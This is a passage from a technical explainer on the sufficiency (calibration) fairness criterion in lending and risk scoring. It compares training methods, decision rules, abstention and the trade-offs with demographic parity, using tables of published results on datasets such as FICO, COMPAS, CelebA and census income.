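A lender that trusts its records, or has corrected them, can aim for sufficiency directly by changing how it trains its model or how it turns scores into decisions. In published experiments, training methods have brought the sufficiency gap below 0.1 with little loss of accuracy. Decision rules can close the gap almost completely, but they require data on each person's group and may treat people with equal scores differently.

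### One best predictor for both groups

Suppose the lender's model looks only at neighbourhood, and 80% of applicants from the east of the city repay in Group 1 but only 60% in Group 2. A predictor fitted to Group 1 would score easterners at 0.8, and one fitted to Group 2 would score them at 0.6. A single predictor for everyone would land in between and be wrong about both groups. Shui and colleagues therefore search for a representation of the applicants, perhaps one that combines neighbourhood with income, on which both groups have the same best predictor. Their objective has two levels:

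minimise over g: L₁(h₁\*, g) + L₂(h₂\*, g) + (κ/2) ‖h₁\* − h₂\*‖²

where hₐ\* minimises Lₐ(h, g) for each group a

The function g produces the representation, Lₐ is the average prediction loss in group a, and κ sets how strongly training pushes the two predictors together. The inner level fits a separate predictor to each group while g stays fixed. The outer level then adjusts g.

With squared error, the best predictor at any value of the representation is the share of people with that value who have positive outcomes. With logistic loss, it is the log-odds of that share. If both groups have the same best predictor, the same value goes with the same outcome rate in each group, which is sufficiency. This method aligns only the representation's relation to the outcome. It doesn't make the representation's distribution the same in both groups, as parity methods do, so Group 2 can still have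 fewer high scorers.

The outer level is hard to compute because any change to g also changes both best predictors. Tracing that effect through every step of inner training takes more time and memory as the number of steps grows. Shui and colleagues avoid this tracing. Because the gradient of the loss is zero at a best predictor, they can calculate how the predictor changes with g from the final predictor alone. The calculation is approximate, and its error can grow with κ.

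The objective closely resembles invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 for models that must work in unfamiliar settings. An image classifier that has seen cows only in pastures may learn to recognise grass. IRM trains on several settings and favours features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. For sufficiency, the groups take the place of the settings. A simple version called IRMv1 uses one predictor h for everyone and adds a penalty:

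prediction loss + λ × Σₐ ‖∇ₕLₐ‖²

If h is the best predictor for a group, no small change to h can reduce that group's loss, so the gradient is zero and the group adds nothing to the penalty. Shui and colleagues compared their method with IRMv1 and a shortcut that penalises the difference between the two groups' gradients.

| | Toxic comments: gap | Toxic comments: accuracy | CelebA: gap | CelebA: accuracy |
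|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.173 | 76.8% | 0.210 | 78.0% |
| IRMv1 | 0.057 | 75.3% | 0.086 | 79.5% |
| Gradient matching | 0.048 | 75.5% | 0.086 | 79.7% |
| Two-level method | 0.051 | 76.0% | 0.074 | 79.4% |

All three methods cut the gap by more than half on the same tasks where the parity methods had mixed effects. Their differences are within the error bars, so the simpler versions appear to do about as well. The two-level method also reduced the regression measure of the gap, from 0.160 to 0.091 for law students' grades and from 0.246 to 0.051 for incomes.

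A lender could draw only limited conclusions from the experiments, for two reasons. First, the two-level method scores each person with their own group's predictor, so the lender would need to know every applicant's group. Second, the proof covers the scores, not the decisions measured in the table. Applying a threshold can break sufficiency even when the score satisfies it, so the proof does not guarantee the smaller gaps found in the experiments.

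### Choosing the training examples

Zhao and colleagues argue that IRMv1 fails in large neural networks. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 11.4 million adjustable weights, while CelebA has about 200,000 images. A network that size can fit its training data almost perfectly in every group. The gradients, and therefore the penalty, then shrink to nearly zero, even if the network relies on features that will cause errors on new images.

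Their alternative searches over training examples instead of network weights, because there are far fewer examples. Each example has a probability of inclusion. The inner level draws a subset and trains a network on it as usual. The outer level computes the IRMv1 penalty over the whole dataset and adjusts the probabilities, most of which end up close to 0 or 1. In the CelebA task, blond men's share of the total example weight rose from under 0.1% to about 20%, although the objective had no term for balance between groups.

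| Sufficiency gap | Toxic comments | CelebA, hair colour | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.173 | 0.210 | 0.160 | 0.276 |
| IRMv1 | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.032 | 0.078 |
| Selected examples | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.036 | 0.068 |

Accuracy fell by half a percentage point or less on all four tasks. The selection method clearly beat IRMv1 on comments and photographs but not on the two tabular datasets, where the networks were smaller, as Zhao and colleagues' explanation predicts. But IRMv1 removed more than half of the gap on the photographs. The image classifier also seems to have been a modest network that used 512 features from a pretrained ResNet-18, so the experiment may not have tested a very large network. When Zhao and colleagues reran the two-level method on toxic comments, they measured a gap of 0.091, whereas the method's inventors had reported 0.051, so developers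 can expect results to vary with the implementation.

The selection method needs a person's group only during training, but training is slow, taking 500 to 2,000 rounds of selection. Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy and the gap stayed fairly stable when they corrupted labels at random. This is reassuring evidence about careless annotators, but weak evidence about errors concentrated in one group, such as the repayments missing from Group 2's records.

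### Many small groups

With hundreds of groups, some will have too few examples to train a separate predictor. Shui, Xu and colleagues handle this in *On Learning Fairness and Accuracy on Multiple Subgroups* by letting the groups share information. Their method keeps a common model and fits a variant of it to each group, with a penalty for differing too much from the common model. It then moves the common model closer to all the variants and repeats both steps. Only the common model is used for prediction, so predictions do not require knowing anyone's group.

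They justify the method with a bound related to Liu and colleagues' theorem. The expected deviation from sufficiency is at most four times the average distance between the common score and each group's own best score. One score can be close to all the best scores only if people with the same recorded facts have similar outcome rates across groups. If those rates differ widely, the bound gives no useful guarantee.

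In one test, the model predicted whether Amazon reviews were positive, and each of 200 customers was treated as a group with 75 to 400 reviews. The expected deviation was about 0.03 lower than with unconstrained training, and accuracy fell slightly. In a second test, on toxic comments about four racial groups, the deviation fell by a similar amount and accuracy barely changed. The penalty on straying had to be moderate. A very weak penalty let the variants overfit their few examples, which hurt both accuracy and sufficiency. When the penalty was very strong, the model learned almost nothing from the data, so accuracy dropped to 55% and the deviation stayed large.

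### Decision rules built on calibrated scores

A lender with calibrated scores can also keep the model unchanged and look for a better decision rule than a single threshold. Benger and Ligett solve this problem exactly for scores with a finite number of values. In their analysis, a rule sets the chance of approval for each score in each group.

They first map which pairs of PPV and FOR are possible within one group. At a given selection rate, the lender gets the highest PPV and the lowest FOR by approving people from the top score down, drawing lots at the last score if there are too few places. A lottery that ignores scores makes both equal to the group's base rate. By using the scores for some applicants and the lottery for the rest, the lender can reach any pair on the straight line between these two pairs. Repeating this for every selection rate fills out a region, with the top-down rules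 along its outer edge.

Sufficiency requires the same pair in every group, so the lender must choose a pair from the overlap of the groups' regions. The best choice lies on the edge of the overlap, because at any overall selection rate a higher PPV means fewer errors. But a point on that edge is usually on the edge of only one group's region. The other group's scores could support a better pair, so the lender has to give up some accuracy for that group to match.

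The three-valued score from the first section shows how this works. Group 1 has 400 people at 0.9, 100 at 0.6 and 500 at 0.2. Group 2 has 100, 100 and 800 people at the same scores. In table cells with two figures, the first is for Group 1.

| | Threshold of 0.5 | Common PPV of 0.84 | Most accurate sufficient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.84, 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| FOR | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
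| People approved | 500, 200 | 472, 125 | 444, 111 |
| Selection-rate gap | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Overall accuracy | 80.5% | 78.8% | 79.1% |

If the lender wants a common PPV of 0.84, Group 2 can reach it with a top-down rule that approves a quarter of its middle scorers, which gives it an FOR of 0.23. Group 1 could have an FOR of 0.20 at the same PPV, so the lender must make its Group 1 decisions less accurate to raise that FOR to 0.23. It could ignore the scores of a random 4% of Group 1 and decide those cases by lottery. It would then refuse about nine people with a score of 0.9 and lend to about ten with a score of 0.2.

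The most accurate rule avoids this because the edges of the two regions happen to cross there. The lender approves everyone at 0.9 and refuses everyone at 0.2. At 0.6 it draws lots, but it approves 44 of the 100 applicants in Group 1 and only 11 of the 100 in Group 2. Enforcing sufficiency on decisions can therefore require the lender to treat people with equal scores differently depending on their group, even though the case for sufficiency began with the idea that they should be treated alike.

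### Results on credit, crime and income data

Benger and Ligett applied the method to FICO credit scores, COMPAS scores and a census survey of Californians, which they used to predict who earned more than $50,000. The groups were Black and white people for the FICO and COMPAS scores, and men and women for the census survey.

| | FICO | COMPAS | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency gap with a threshold | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
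| Sufficiency gap with the new rule | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Common PPV | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Common FOR | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy with a threshold | 88.19% | 66.29% | 81.90% |
| Accuracy with the new rule | 86.76% | 65.63% | 81.67% |

The income result is the most informative about practice. Benger and Ligett trained a model, calibrated its scores separately for men and women, and tested the rule on new data in 100 random splits. The zeros for FICO and COMPAS come from calculations that treat the scores as exactly calibrated. For COMPAS, Benger and Ligett assumed sufficiency by giving each score the same reoffending rate in both groups. They also prove that if calibration is off by at most ε, the groups' PPVs differ by at most 2ε, and so do their FORs. In the income data, both differences typically stayed below one percentage point, even when they used only a tenth of the calibration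 data.

The best FICO rule is a simple cut-off for Black borrowers, but no cut-off achieves the required pair for white borrowers. With COMPAS, the rule classifies every Black defendant who scores 5 or more as high risk, while the nearest simple cut-off for white defendants is 6.

### Passing over the best candidates

In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) earlier studied the same problem for continuous scores. They asked what a decision-maker who cares only about its own returns would do if a regulator imposed equal PPV, equal FOR or both. Equal PPV alone may lead it to pick the least promising people in one group, whereas under demographic parity it still picks the most promising people in each group.

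In one example, a bank gains 7 on each loan that is repaid and loses 3 on each default. The larger group has a base rate of repayment of 0.39, and the smaller group, a tenth of the size, has a base rate of 0.60. Without a constraint, the bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.30. The share of borrowers who repay (PPV) is then 0.51 in the larger group and 0.63 in the smaller. To equalise the two, the bank could become much stricter with the larger group, but it would lose many profitable loans. It earns more by lowering the smaller group's PPV to 0.56, which it does by refusing applicants in that group whose chance of repaying is above 0.84 and lending to all the others in that group.

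Equal PPV can also hurt the group a regulator meant to protect. Baumann and colleagues trained a model on the COMPAS data and considered a court that regards releasing a future reoffender as ten times worse than detaining someone who would not reoffend. Without a constraint, the court detains everyone with a risk above 15%. Under equal PPV, it detains white defendants with a risk above 27% and everyone else with a risk above 5%.

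Requiring equal FOR as well rules out some of these solutions but introduces the random refusals described above. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule satisfying sufficiency is generally unfair within every group except one, because it selects some people over more promising members of the same group. The exception to this result is a rule at a point where the edges of the groups' regions cross, such as the lender's most accurate rule.

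### Letting the classifier abstain

Another approach is to let the classifier decline to decide some cases. Canetti and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and Benger and Ligett describe it briefly. With the three-valued score, the lender could approve everyone at 0.9, refuse everyone at 0.2 and pass the middle scorers to a loan officer. The classifier's PPV would be 0.90 and its FOR 0.20 in both groups, without a lottery and with the same rule for everyone.

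Abstaining delays the same number of applicants in each group here, because each has 100 middle scorers. If one group had many more, more of its members would have to wait and answer further questions. Sufficiency also covers only the cases the classifier decides. If the loan officer approved all the middle scorers, the lender's final decisions would match those of the 0.5 threshold and have the same sufficiency gap. Abstaining is most useful when someone can gather better information about the doubtful cases before deciding them.

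### When no rule exists

Exact sufficiency may be impossible, because the common PPV must be higher than every group's base rate but no higher than any group's top score. If half of Group 1 repay and nobody in Group 2 scores above 0.45, no common PPV works for both. Each additional group can further narrow the range of values that work for every group, and Benger and Ligett suggest that with many groups it may be better to minimise the differences in PPV and FOR than to require them to be equal.

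Read literally, sufficiency still leaves the lender one option, which is to approve everyone in Group 1 and nobody in Group 2. All approved applicants would then belong to one group and all refused applicants to the other, so neither set could contain a difference between groups that would violate the criterion. Benger and Ligett treat this as a degenerate case. A regulator who wrote sufficiency into law would need to exclude it explicitly.

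Even where a good rule exists, using it may be illegal. Benger and Ligett, as well as Baumann and colleagues, derive rules that set different approval chances by group, and US law prohibits employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

### The cost to parity

Under sufficiency, the selection-rate gap equals the base-rate gap divided by PPV − FOR. For FICO, PPV − FOR is 0.68, so the selection-rate gap must be about 1.5 times the base-rate gap. If repayment rates differed by 20 percentage points, approval rates would differ by about 30. For income the multiplier is 1.6, and for the much weaker COMPAS predictions it is 3.2.

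A threshold also produces unequal selection rates, but in all three datasets the sufficient rule makes them more unequal. With a threshold, the group with the higher base rate has both the higher PPV and the higher FOR. To equalize them across groups, the lender has to approve more people in that group, which lowers its PPV and FOR, or fewer in the other group, which raises that group's. Either change widens the selection-rate gap. Benger and Ligett's figures, combined with the general identity for base-rate gaps, imply that it widens by at least 10 percentage points for FICO, at least 6 for COMPAS and between 5 and 6 for income. Shui, Xu and colleagues also warn that controlling sufficiency would make demographic parity worse, which matters if a regulator wants parity.

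### Compromises

Judging from the lender's original two-score table, a mild parity penalty seems unlikely to achieve most of the gain in parity with only a small part of the loss in sufficiency. Before any penalty, the table has a selection-rate gap of 0.30 and no sufficiency gap.

| How the lender narrows the selection-rate gap | Sufficiency gap at 0.15 | Sufficiency gap at full parity |
|---|---|---|
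| Refuse high scorers in Group 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Approve low scorers in Group 2 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Do equal amounts of both | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Going halfway to parity already produces at least 60% of the sufficiency gap found at full parity, because the first changes widen the gap most. A lender that minimised a weighted sum of the two gaps along any of these routes would therefore either go all the way to parity or stay where it was, depending on the weights. To get an intermediate result, it would have to cap one gap and minimise the other. A mild penalty gives a better trade-off when the model starts with a large sufficiency gap caused by a misleading cue.

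Comparing selection rates only within strata can reconcile the two criteria, but it weakens the parity requirement. The lender that approved everyone in the north of the city and nobody in the south satisfied sufficiency, and it satisfied parity within each neighbourhood, but overall it approved 50% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on why a smaller share of Group 2 lives in the north.

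Better features help with both criteria, up to a limit. If the lender could identify every repayer, accuracy would rise, there would be no sufficiency gap, and the selection-rate gap would fall from 0.30 to 0.18, which is the difference in base rates. Only a change in the base rates could reduce the selection-rate gap further without giving up sufficiency.

Few of the methods above directly address the trade-off between sufficiency and parity. Benger and Ligett look for a compromise between sufficiency and separation instead. Among the FICO rules that satisfy sufficiency, the one closest to separation has an accuracy of 86.59%, only 0.17 points below the best. The same search could find the sufficient rule with the smallest selection-rate gap, which is the one with the largest PPV − FOR. In *Fairness-Aware Class Imbalanced Learning on Multiple Subgroups*, Tarzanagh, Hou and colleagues adapt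 the many-group method to rare outcomes and measure sufficiency, parity and separation side by side, but their training objective targets sufficiency and balanced accuracy and has no term for parity.

A lender can trade some sufficiency for a smaller selection-rate gap only with a method that accepts approximate sufficiency, because exact sufficiency fixes the gap once the lender has chosen a PPV and an FOR. Benger and Ligett cite several approximate methods, including the OxonFair toolkit (Delaney et al., 2024). A lender using such a method could set a maximum sufficiency gap of, say, 0.05 and then bring selection rates as close together as that limit allows. In the two-score example, refusing 100 of Group 1's 500 high scorers would reach that limit and narrow the selection-rate gap from 0.30 to 0.20, but 80 of those 100 people would have repaid.
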